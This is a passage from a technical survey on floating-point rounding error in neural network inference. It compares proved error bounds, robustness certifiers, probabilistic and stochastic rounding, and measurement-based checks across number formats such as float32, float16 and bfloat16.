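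Other bounding methods can avoid these limits of interval arithmetic. For example, in the network for 1 − |x|, affine arithmetic replaces the ReLUs with lines of slope 0.5 and −0.5. The slopes cancel and the remaining terms give the output range [1 − r, 1], so the proof works for every r below 1.

### Why floating-point networks escape it

The 2025 theorem from Hwang and colleagues seems to contradict this limit. They prove that floating-point networks exist whose interval analysis returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. One of these networks solves the three-point task once the inputs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

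Both theorems are correct. The 2021 proof depends on continuity, which floating-point networks lack. In exact arithmetic, the output must pass through zero on its way from negative to positive, but a floating-point network can jump from −1 at one number to 1 at the next representable number. A floating-point network also has to be correct on only finitely many inputs, since float32 has about two billion numbers between −1 and 1.

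Hwang and colleagues use rounding to create the jumps. Their construction sends every input below a threshold to one value and every input above it to another, because rounding removes the remaining differences. It works even without an activation function, since rounding alone makes the layers nonlinear.

The construction is impractical because it represents a set of inputs using a separate subnetwork for every box that fits inside the set, and the number of boxes is astronomical for an image.

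Loose ranges loosen the error bounds that depend on them, although neither theorem is about the distance between computed and exact outputs. The 2021 theorem covers networks that compute without rounding, and the intervals in the 2025 theorem enclose only the computed values.

### One error magnitude per layer

Murray's recursion stores a single number D for each layer, an upper bound on the length of the error vector (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). A second number, r, bounds the length of the vector of exact values.

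The recursion uses the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. Suppose a layer with n inputs receives exact values h and computed values ĥ. Its output error then has three parts:

- The inherited error passes through W and has a length of at most ‖W‖D.
- Rounding in the weighted sums changes each weight by at most γₙ times its size. The computed inputs have a length of at most r + D, so this adds at most γₙ‖|W|‖(r + D).
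- Adding the bias rounds once more, which contributes at most v((1 + γₙ)‖|W|‖(r + D) + ‖b‖).

ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors. With κ = γₙ + v(1 + γₙ), the three parts combine to

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + v‖b‖,

r′ = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖,

plus a tiny term for underflow. Murray defines γₙ as (1 + v)ⁿ − 1, which is slightly smaller than nv/(1 − nv) and exists for every n.

The norm-based recursion gives an error bound of 0.072 for the two-input network in bfloat16, close to the 0.0693 from the unit-by-unit recursion. The difference is much larger in the ten-layer example, where ‖W‖ is about 2, so the bound on an inherited error roughly doubles at each layer instead of growing eightfold. The norm-based recursion does better there because ‖W‖ takes the signs of the weights into account, while the unit-by-unit recursion uses |W|, which discards them.

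| Error in one output after ten layers | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Typical error | 1 |
| Largest possible error | 8 |
| Norm-based bound | 10,000 |
| Interval bound | 1,000,000,000 |

The norm-based bound is still far too high, mainly because of depth. Each matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, so the bound for ten layers is 2^10, or about 1,000. But when one layer stretches a vector by the full factor of 2, the next layer rarely does the same, so the product of all ten matrices lengthens a vector by a factor of only about 5.

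The same example shows why the number format matters so much. With exact inputs and no biases, dividing the formula for D′ by the one for r′ gives

1 + D′/r′ = (1 + κq)(1 + D/r), where q = ‖|W|‖/‖W‖.

Here q is about 4. In float32, κ is 0.000006, and after ten layers the error bound is 0.024% of the limit on the output's length. In float16, κ is 0.05, so the factor is 1.2 per layer, and after ten layers the error bound is more than five times that limit.

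Overestimating the norms also loosens the bounds. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is an easily computed upper limit on ‖W‖, but in the example it is 10, while ‖W‖ is 2. On Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied across the layers, the overestimate reached 10^4 to 10^10, which was enough to make every certificate fail.

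Murray therefore replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm, and does this 12 times in all. The final step takes the Frobenius norm of the result, then 12 square roots to undo the squarings, which also shrink the overestimate. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the Frobenius norm can be up to 10 times the spectral norm, and the square roots reduce this factor to at most 10^(1/4096), an overestimate of less than 0.1%.

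### Charging rounding to every product

GPUPoly, described in the previous section, slightly widens every product to allow for rounding. It traces each unit back through the layers, so later multiplications amplify this extra width. Murray instead waits until the end and subtracts one total allowance for rounding from the margin between two classes.

Murray compared the two programs in 2026 on five image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the program also proves robust. "Recursion" uses only the formulas above, and "with measurements" adds information from a float64 run.

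| Classifier | Murray, exact arithmetic | Float32, recursion | Float32, with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Colour photographs | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

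Murray's certifier with measurements keeps 76.6% to 99.9% of its exact-arithmetic result in float32. The recursion alone keeps 47% for the photograph classifier and at least 96% for the other classifiers. GPUPoly keeps 1.3% to 99.6%. For the photograph classifier, GPUPoly has the better result in exact arithmetic, but its allowance for rounding removes more than 90% of it.

The comparison favours GPUPoly in several ways. GPUPoly's standard float32 mode runs the analysis itself in float32 and proves almost nothing on four of the five classifiers, so Murray kept the more precise float64 analysis and changed only the widening of each product to match float32. This modified version does not fully cover the float32 rounding of additions or inputs. GPUPoly also had to cover a smaller set of input changes.

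All five networks were trained with a method that limits how fast the output can change with the input. This suits a norm-based method, which might do worse on an ordinarily trained network.

Like Murray's certifier, GPUPoly loses nothing in float64 and certifies no image in float16.

The photographs lose the most because their input vectors are large. Their average allowance for rounding was 109% of the allowance for input changes, compared with 8% for the 62-class character classifier. Widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units also increased the loss on a particle-physics task, from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

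### Splitting the inputs

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes can remove the looseness caused by lost correlations and unstable ReLUs. In the network for 1 − |x| with x between −0.8 and 0.8, interval arithmetic gives [−0.6, 1]. If the program analyses [−0.8, 0] and [0, 0.8] separately, one ReLU is zero in each half, and both halves give the true range, [0.2, 1].

But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the digit network's 784 inputs produces about 10^236 boxes. A program can instead split on the state of each unstable ReLU, but each split can double the number of cases. Splitting also has little effect on aligned roundings, because the network performs the same number of rounded operations even when a box contains only one point.

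### Analysing single inputs

When the input is a single point, its range has zero width, so the exact value at each neuron is fixed. A ReLU is then unstable only if its input is so close to zero that rounding could change its sign.

For a single input, Murray also replaces most of the error bound with a measurement. The program runs the network in float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two last-hidden-layer vectors. The float32 error is at most this distance plus the tiny proved bound on the float64 error, so the bound remains sound without treating the float64 values as exact.

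A robustness certificate must also cover nearby inputs, and the program cannot measure all of them. For these inputs, Murray keeps the recursion but replaces r with the measured length of each layer's vector plus the most that the permitted input change can add to that length.

In the ten-layer example, a typical vector keeps its length, while r grows 1,000-fold. The float32 error bound, 0.024% of r, is therefore about 25% of the actual output's length. Using the measured length at every layer reduces the bound to about 5%.

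This approach requires an additional float64 run for each input, and the user needs the inputs before deployment. Certification takes two to three and a half times as long, but still averages no more than about 16 milliseconds.

### Probabilistic bounds

Rounding errors rarely all have the same sign. If they behave like random numbers with mean zero, the sum of n errors grows with the square root of n instead of n.

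Beuzeville and colleagues build on a theorem by Connolly and others that makes this precise. It replaces γₙ with

exp((λ√n·v + nv²)/(1 − v)) − 1,

which is about λ√n·v when v is small. The user chooses λ. For each chain of up to n roundings, the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2).

The digit network has 784 inputs, so √n is 28. It also has about 0.7 million weights, and each product passes through its own chain of roundings, so λ has to be about 6.2 to keep the total probability of failure below 1% for one image. The bound therefore becomes only about 4.5 times smaller (28/6.2).

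| Format | Worst-case factor for 784 inputs | Probabilistic factor, λ = 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000047 | 0.000010 |
| float16 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| bfloat16 | none | 1.0 |

These factors multiply the sum of the absolute products. The probabilistic bound is a useful improvement in float16. In bfloat16 it exists but is of little use, because it allows an error as large as that sum.

The theorem also assumes that each rounding error has mean zero whatever the previous errors were. Ordinary rounding is deterministic and can break this assumption. If a machine starts from 1 in bfloat16 and adds 2^−9 four hundred times, it rounds down every time and returns 1 instead of 1.78. The error is 0.78, while the formula with λ = 3 gives a bound of 0.49 that should hold with a probability of about 98%.

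Stochastic rounding satisfies the assumption. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so 1 + 2^−9 becomes 1.0078125 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. But the hardware has to support it, and the same input can give different outputs on different runs.

### Controlling the error at each step

Another approach is to reduce the actual error where it matters most, without proving a bound for the whole network. El arar and colleagues do this by using the unit-by-unit analysis described earlier and recomputing only the sensitive units in higher precision. According to Murray, their error analysis covers only the given input and assumes no overflow.

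*LAMP* extends the idea to language models. It recomputes only the values whose errors the next operation would amplify. Its rule for activation functions is essentially the one from El arar and colleagues, and its main new application is the softmax inside attention.

Suppose softmax turns a score y into a probability z. A small relative error δ in the score changes it by |y|δ, which changes its probability by about z(1 − z)|y|δ. The other probabilities together change by the same amount in the opposite direction. *LAMP* therefore recomputes a score if

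2z(1 − z)|y| > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user chooses. With τ = 0.1 and a score of 10, the rule recomputes the score if its probability is 0.5, where the left side is 5. It leaves the score alone if the probability is 0.0001 or 0.999, because the left side is then 0.002 or 0.02.

The experiments used GPT-2 XL, a small language model by current standards, on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. Only the attention scores used low precision, and the reference was the same model in float32. The tests used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved from the reference.

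| Scores recomputed in float32 | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 12-fold |
| 1.6% | 83-fold |
| 7.6% | 385-fold |

The improvement depended on which scores were recomputed. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect. Choosing the scores with the most cancellation in their own sums did not help either, because an error in those scores may barely change the softmax output.

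The experiments simulated low precision in software, so they do not show whether the method saves time. The rule also needs all the probabilities for a token at once, but fast attention programs avoid storing them. *LAMP* limits the rounding error only at each step and gives no proved bound on the error in the final output.

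## Comparison with a reference output on sampled inputs

Most engineers who move a network to a lower-precision number format compare its outputs on test inputs with reference outputs from a more precise format, and never compute an error bound. The comparison takes two runs per input and works for any network they can run, including language models with billions of parameters.

### The usual procedure

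Suppose an engineer wants to run a digit classifier in bfloat16 and has 10,000 test images. A careful comparison has four steps:

1. Round the weights to bfloat16 and copy the rounded weights into a float64 version of the network. Float64 represents every bfloat16 number exactly, so both versions have the same weights.
2. Run both versions on every image.
3. For each image, record the largest difference between the two outputs and whether the predicted class changed.
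4. Report the largest difference over all images, the median difference, the number of images that exceed a chosen tolerance, and the number of changed predictions.

If the float64 version keeps the original float32 weights, the differences also include the effect of quantizing the weights. The engineer may need to know this combined difference before releasing the converted network, but it is not comparable with a bound on rounding error alone.

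Test accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements because it stays the same when rounding corrects as many labels as it makes wrong. Murray added constants of three and four million to the last hidden layers of a clothing classifier and a colour-photograph classifier, as in the altered digit classifier from the first section. Both lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but a search found nearby images with a different float32 label for 204 clothing images and 370 photographs that an exact-arithmetic certifier had declared safe. Comparing the float32 outputs with float64 outputs would have exposed the larger rounding errors.

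### Combined tolerances

An absolute tolerance is too strict for large outputs, and a relative tolerance is too strict for outputs near zero. Test software therefore often combines them and accepts a result if

|computed − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|.

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function for this test with default values of a = 10^−8 and r = 10^−5. For bfloat16 the tolerances have to be much larger. With a = 0.001 and r = 0.01:

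| Reference | Computed | Difference | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,700 | 65,536 | 164 | 657 | pass |
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | pass |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.006 | fail |

The relative part dominates for references above a/r, which is 0.1 here, and the absolute part dominates below it.

A classifier can pass the test and still change its label. The scores of 20.05 and 20.01 from the first section tie at 20 in bfloat16, although both rounding errors are well within the allowed 0.2. The engineer therefore also has to count changed predictions.

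### What a sample without failures shows

If a fraction p of all inputs fail the test, then n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.0003, this probability is about 0.05, and it is smaller for larger p. So if 10,000 inputs all pass, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

For other sample sizes the limit is about 3/n, so showing that fewer than one input in a million fails takes about three million inputs. The limit is higher if any inputs fail. One failure in 10,000 inputs gives a limit of about 0.047%, and three give about 0.078%.

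Even a failure rate of 0.03% could mean up to 3,000 failures a day for a service that processes ten million images daily.

The result applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the sample. If the test images come from a clean data set and users upload blurred photographs, the 0.03% no longer applies. The result also holds only for the execution environment used in the test.

By the same calculation, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of inputs have an error larger than the largest one in the sample. But the sample gives no limit on how much larger those errors can be. Suppose one input in 100,000 lies so close to a routing boundary in a mixture-of-experts network that rounding sends it to a different expert. A sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such input, however large the resulting error.

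### Errors in the reference

The rounding errors in a float64 reference are usually negligible, but some calculations fail in the same way in float32 and float64. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) describes one that can occur in transformers, where a layer replaces a stored number x with a new number y by adding y − x to x. If x is 1 and y is 2^−60, y − x rounds to −1 in both formats, so the result is 0. The difference between the two outputs is then zero, although each has a relative error of 100%.

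Roy and Karmakar compute the reference output with exact fractions, which is practical for small networks. This takes too long for larger ones, so Murray's method, covered at the end of this section, uses a proved bound on the reference's error instead.

### Bounds beside measured errors

For shallow networks, a proved bound can be fairly close to the measured error. For the float32 income-tax network, the proved bound was about ten times the largest measured error. The gap is usually much wider for deeper networks.

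Roy and Karmakar measured it for a transformer whose weights they wrote by hand. One pass through the network performs one step of an algorithm that looks for cause-and-effect relations in data. The versions they tested for rounding have 10 to 14 layers. To bound the error, they store a limit on the size and a limit on the error of every number. If two numbers have sizes of at most A and B and errors of at most a and b, their product has an error of at most

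Ab + aB + ab,

plus the rounding of the product itself. Like the error recursion from the section on interval arithmetic, this ignores all cancellation between errors.

They ran 45 cases in each of three formats, with exact fractions as the reference. Every measured error was below its bound.

| Format | Largest measured error in the main output | Median ratio of bound to measured error |
|---|---|---|
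| float16 | 7.0 × 10^−4 | 6,960 |
| float32 | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 6,270 |
| float64 | 2.1 × 10^−16 | 8,270 |

The ratio hardly depends on the format, because a smaller unit roundoff shrinks the bound and the error by almost the same factor. A ratio of this size corresponds to about 13 bits of precision, which is the difference between float16 and float32. A user who relied on the bound would therefore choose float32 to get accuracy that float16 already achieves on the tested inputs.

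In six cases, the float16 bounds also allowed intermediate values above 65,504, so they could not rule out overflow, although every value in the actual runs stayed finite. The ratios may differ for trained networks, since most of the weights here are simple constants such as 1 and 2 that copy numbers from place to place.

*Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag et al., 2024) compares affine-arithmetic bounds with measured errors for ResNet18, a trained 18-layer image classifier. Geyer and colleagues wanted number formats that aviation authorities could approve for aircraft, so they converted the network to fixed-point numbers of various lengths. Each conversion introduces an error of at most 2^−f, where f is the number of fractional bits, and affine arithmetic carries these errors through the layers. The bounds grew so much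 with the number of layers that the team judged static analysis "not useful in practice" and chose the word length from measurements instead.

This is one method on one network, and tighter analyses exist. But relying on measurements is easier to defend for fixed-point numbers than for floating-point ones. Fixed-point sums don't depend on the order of addition, so a test result carries over to any chip that uses the same word lengths and rounding rule, though it still doesn't bound the error on untested inputs.

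A proof is easier when the output only has to be the right whole number. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, adds circuits for exact arithmetic to pretrained language models by calculating the necessary weights directly, without training. To decide how much to carry to the next digit, the circuit compares a whole number with thresholds such as 9.5 and 19.5. An error below 0.5 cannot move the number across a threshold. For values up to 81, Sah proves these bounds:

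| Arithmetic | Error bound | Below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.15 | yes |
| float32, with weights stored in bfloat16 | 0.24 | yes |
| TF32 matrix units | 0.31 | yes |
| bfloat16, with sums in float32 | 1.43 | no |

In bfloat16, the bound exceeds 0.5 for values above 28, so it does not prove the circuit correct for them. On 1,200 sampled six-digit problems, the bfloat16 circuit solved all of them inside Qwen 3.5 4B and 99.17% inside Granite 4.2 3B, which is about ten wrong answers. The float32 circuit solved every problem in both models, so rounding probably caused the ten errors. The missing proof therefore reflected real failures in Granite, but it may only reflect a loose bound in Qwen, where 1,200 correct answers show that the failure rate is below about 0.25%, not that it is zero.

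### Estimating the error by random rounding

Stochastic arithmetic, the random rounding method behind PROMISE, estimates rounding error without a high-precision reference. It rounds the result of each operation up or down with equal probability. Digits that agree across several runs are probably correct.

PROMISE uses three runs, and Ferro and colleagues report that more runs would not improve the estimate. If s is the standard deviation of the three results, Student's t-distribution gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about 2.5s on either side of their average.

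The two-input network shows how this works and how it can fail. For x₁ = 1.0078125 and x₂ = 0.50390625, the exact output is 1.0078125. Two of the operations have to round in bfloat16, so with random rounding each run returns

- 1 with probability 1/4
- 1.0078125 with probability 1/2
- 1.015625 with probability 1/4.

If the three runs return one of each, the average is 1.0078125 and s is 0.0078. The estimated error is at most 0.019, or about 2%, which leaves between one and two reliable decimal digits. But with probability 1/32, all three runs return the same wrong value, so s is zero and the result appears fully accurate.

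CADNA, the software library behind PROMISE, works much like Lauter and Volkova's C++ class. It replaces each number with an object that holds three randomly rounded values and a count of the correct digits. PROMISE also takes its reference result from CADNA, so the reference comes with a count of its correct digits. Other tools that choose precision by trial runs often don't check the rounding errors in their reference.

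Stochastic rounding, described in the previous section, is instead meant to make the result itself more accurate. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026) tests it on DistilGPT-2, a small language model with six blocks. A software emulator rounds every operation in selected parts of the model to a chosen number of bits. The paper measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

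With 6 significant bits in the feed-forward layers, perplexity rose to 1.15 times its full-precision value under stochastic rounding and 2.21 times under rounding to nearest. These layers contain sums of 3,072 products, and rounding to nearest can lose every small term once the running sum is large. In the last layer, which scores the possible next words, rounding to nearest worked better. Random errors there shift the words' scores by different amounts, which makes the predictions worse. Much of the random error from the feed-forward layers shifts all the scores equally, which does not change the softmax output.

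Neither kind of bound from the earlier sections would have justified using 6 bits. For 3,072 products, the worst-case formula has nv = 48, so it gives no bound. The square-root rule for stochastic rounding allows an error of about 1.7 times the sum of the absolute products, even before applying a safety factor. The measured loss was only 15% at 6 bits and 0.3% at 8 bits. But perplexity is an average over a whole text, so these figures could hide large errors on a few words.

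### Proved and measured limits for single operations

TAO, Yao and colleagues' system for checking remote servers, combines proved bounds with measurements to set the largest acceptable difference between honest servers.

The proved bounds cover one operation at a time. In softmax, for example, the program tracks errors through subtracting the largest score, taking exponentials, adding them and dividing. It then starts afresh at the next operation, using inputs that both parties have agreed on. This avoids the growth that makes bounds for whole networks so loose.

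The bounds are not fully rigorous because the formulas omit products of errors and the program does not account for rounding in its own calculations. For long sums, Yao and colleagues prefer the probabilistic formula with λ = 4, which gives a confidence of about 99.9% for each sum if the rounding errors behave randomly.

The measured limits come from running 50 inputs on four types of GPU. For each operation and each pair of GPUs, the program calculates the absolute and relative differences between their output values. It records the 1st to 100th percentiles of these differences. Percentiles allow comparisons between inputs of different lengths, whose outputs have different numbers of values. The program keeps the largest result for each percentile and triples it as a safety margin.

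The gap of 100 to 1,000 times between bounds and measurements, mentioned in the first section, comes from two transformers, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were mostly between 10^−6 and 10^−5, while the bounds were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, typical bounds and differences were both around 10^−5. The measured differences did not grow steadily from the first operation to the last.

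If someone disputes a server's result, the two parties narrow the disagreement to one operation. An output outside the proved bound counts as wrong. If the output is within the bound but looks suspicious, a committee reruns the operation and applies the measured limits.

TAO raised no false alarms in a test with 1,000 honest runs, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.3% for similar inputs and processors. However, the measured limits describe disagreement between float32 runs. They exclude any error that all four processors share, so they don't estimate the distance from the exact result.

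### When two formats produce different texts

In a language model, a single changed token (a word or part of a word) can alter the rest of the text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in bfloat16 and float16, always choosing the most probable token. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of the prompts.

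Even rare errors can produce such high rates. If 0.45% of tokens change, about 59% of 200-token texts contain at least one change. Du and colleagues observed that share for a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 mathematics problems.

Rounding errors accumulated inside the model for both the changed and the unchanged texts, but the two groups differed in the margin between the two highest-scoring tokens. The median margin at the point of comparison was about 0.00001 in the 59 changed texts and about 5.9 in the unchanged ones. In 30 of the changed texts, the two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16.

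Once the two runs generate different tokens, their inputs differ, so later differences no longer measure rounding alone. To measure rounding over a whole text, an engineer has to feed both runs the same tokens.

Whether the differences matter depends on the task. Du and colleagues also had two models write short programs and ran the programs through tests:

| Model | Identical text | Same test result |
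|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 32% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.2% | 97.6% |

Qwen solved about half of the programming problems, so the agreement doesn't just come from the model failing every problem in both formats. On mathematics problems, though, changing the format switched 19% of its answers between right and wrong.

Recalculating the last layer in float32 when the margin is below 0.001 removes some of the differences. This happens for about 1% of tokens and adds less than 4% to the running time. On one type of processor, it raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models that benefited. It made no difference for some models, and the benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests together. The method resembles rerunning a classifier in higher precision when the top class leads by too little,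 but its threshold comes from experiments instead of a proved error bound.

### Murray's hybrid bound

As the previous section explained, Murray limits the float32 error at a single input by adding a measured distance to a proved bound on the float64 error. If h stands for the exact values in the last hidden layer, ĥ for the float32 values and h* for the float64 values, then

‖ĥ − h‖ ≤ ‖ĥ − h*‖ + ‖h* − h‖ ≤ measured distance + D*.

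Here D* is the bound that Murray's layer-by-layer recursion gives for the float64 run. Both runs must use exactly the same weights, and neither may overflow.

D* can be very loose and still be small enough. In the ten-layer example from the previous section, the interval bound grew by a factor of a billion, so an initial float64 error of 10^−16 gives a bound of only 10^−7. With twenty such layers, the bound would reach about 100, and the reference would need a more precise format than float64.

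The last layer then turns the hidden values into class scores. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the weights for two classes and bᵢ and bⱼ their biases. If D bounds the error in the hidden values and r bounds their length, the gap between the two scores is off by at most

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖D + κ‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖(r + D) + v(|bᵢ| + |bⱼ|),

plus a tiny term for underflow. As before, κ is slightly larger than γₙ. The first term carries the existing error to the gap, where part of it cancels if the two classes have similar weights. The other terms cover the rounding in the last layer itself. They add the absolute weights because the machine rounds the two scores separately, so these errors need not cancel.

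In Murray's robustness check, this formula gives both E₁, for the original input, and E₂, for every input within the permitted distance t. Replacing D with the measured distance plus D* reduces E₁. E₂ still relies on the recursion, but with this limit on the length of each layer's values:

measured length + t × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖Wₗ‖ + D*.

The middle term is the most that the permitted input change can add to the length by layer l.

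Suppose the computed gap between two classes is 0.38 and the permitted input change can reduce it by up to 0.36. Subtracting E₁ = 0.01 and E₂ = 0.02 as well leaves a gap of −0.01, so the certificate fails. If a measurement reduces E₁ to 0.001, the gap is −0.001 and the certificate still fails. If the measured lengths then reduce E₂ to 0.008, the gap is 0.011 and the certificate succeeds.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray's program certified and the network classified correctly.

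| Information used | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Particle collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds alone | 16.96 | 59.13 |
| Measured error at the input | 25.57 | 59.98 |
| Measured error and measured lengths | 27.52 | 61.97 |
| Exact arithmetic, for comparison | 35.95 | 62.69 |

For the photographs, the measurements recovered just over half of the loss from rounding, mostly by measuring the error at the input. For the particle collisions, they recovered four fifths of the loss, mostly by using the measured lengths. The gain from using measured lengths depends on how far they fall below the worst-case limits.

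The certificate still holds if the deployed machine adds numbers in a different order from the test run. The measurement only helps to locate the exact gap at the original input. E₂ covers rounding on the deployed machine, and its formula holds for any order of addition.

Searching for failures gives an upper limit on how many photographs can be certified. For at least 33.4% of the photographs, an attack found a nearby image that the float32 network labels differently. The hybrid method certified 32.95%, including wrongly classified images, which leaves about a third undecided. Even in exact arithmetic, with no rounding, 20.5% remain undecided.

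Measurements don't rescue float16, because the rounding terms for the last layer and for all the nearby inputs remain worst-case bounds.

| | Proved bound | Comparison on samples | Hybrid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Limits the error for every input and execution that the assumptions cover | Estimates how often failures occur for similar inputs in the tested environment | Limits the error at a measured input; with the recursion, also covers all inputs nearby |
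| Cost | From about three runs' worth of computation to hours per class, depending on the method | Two runs per input | One extra float64 run per input plus the bound calculations; about 14 milliseconds per photograph |
| Scale | Small and medium-sized networks; often too loose for deep ones | Any network the user can run, including large language models | Dense ReLU classifiers with up to 12 hidden layers in Murray's tests |
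| Typical failure | The bound is too large to support the cheaper format | The sample misses rare inputs with large errors | The worst-case terms for nearby inputs are still too large, as in float16 |
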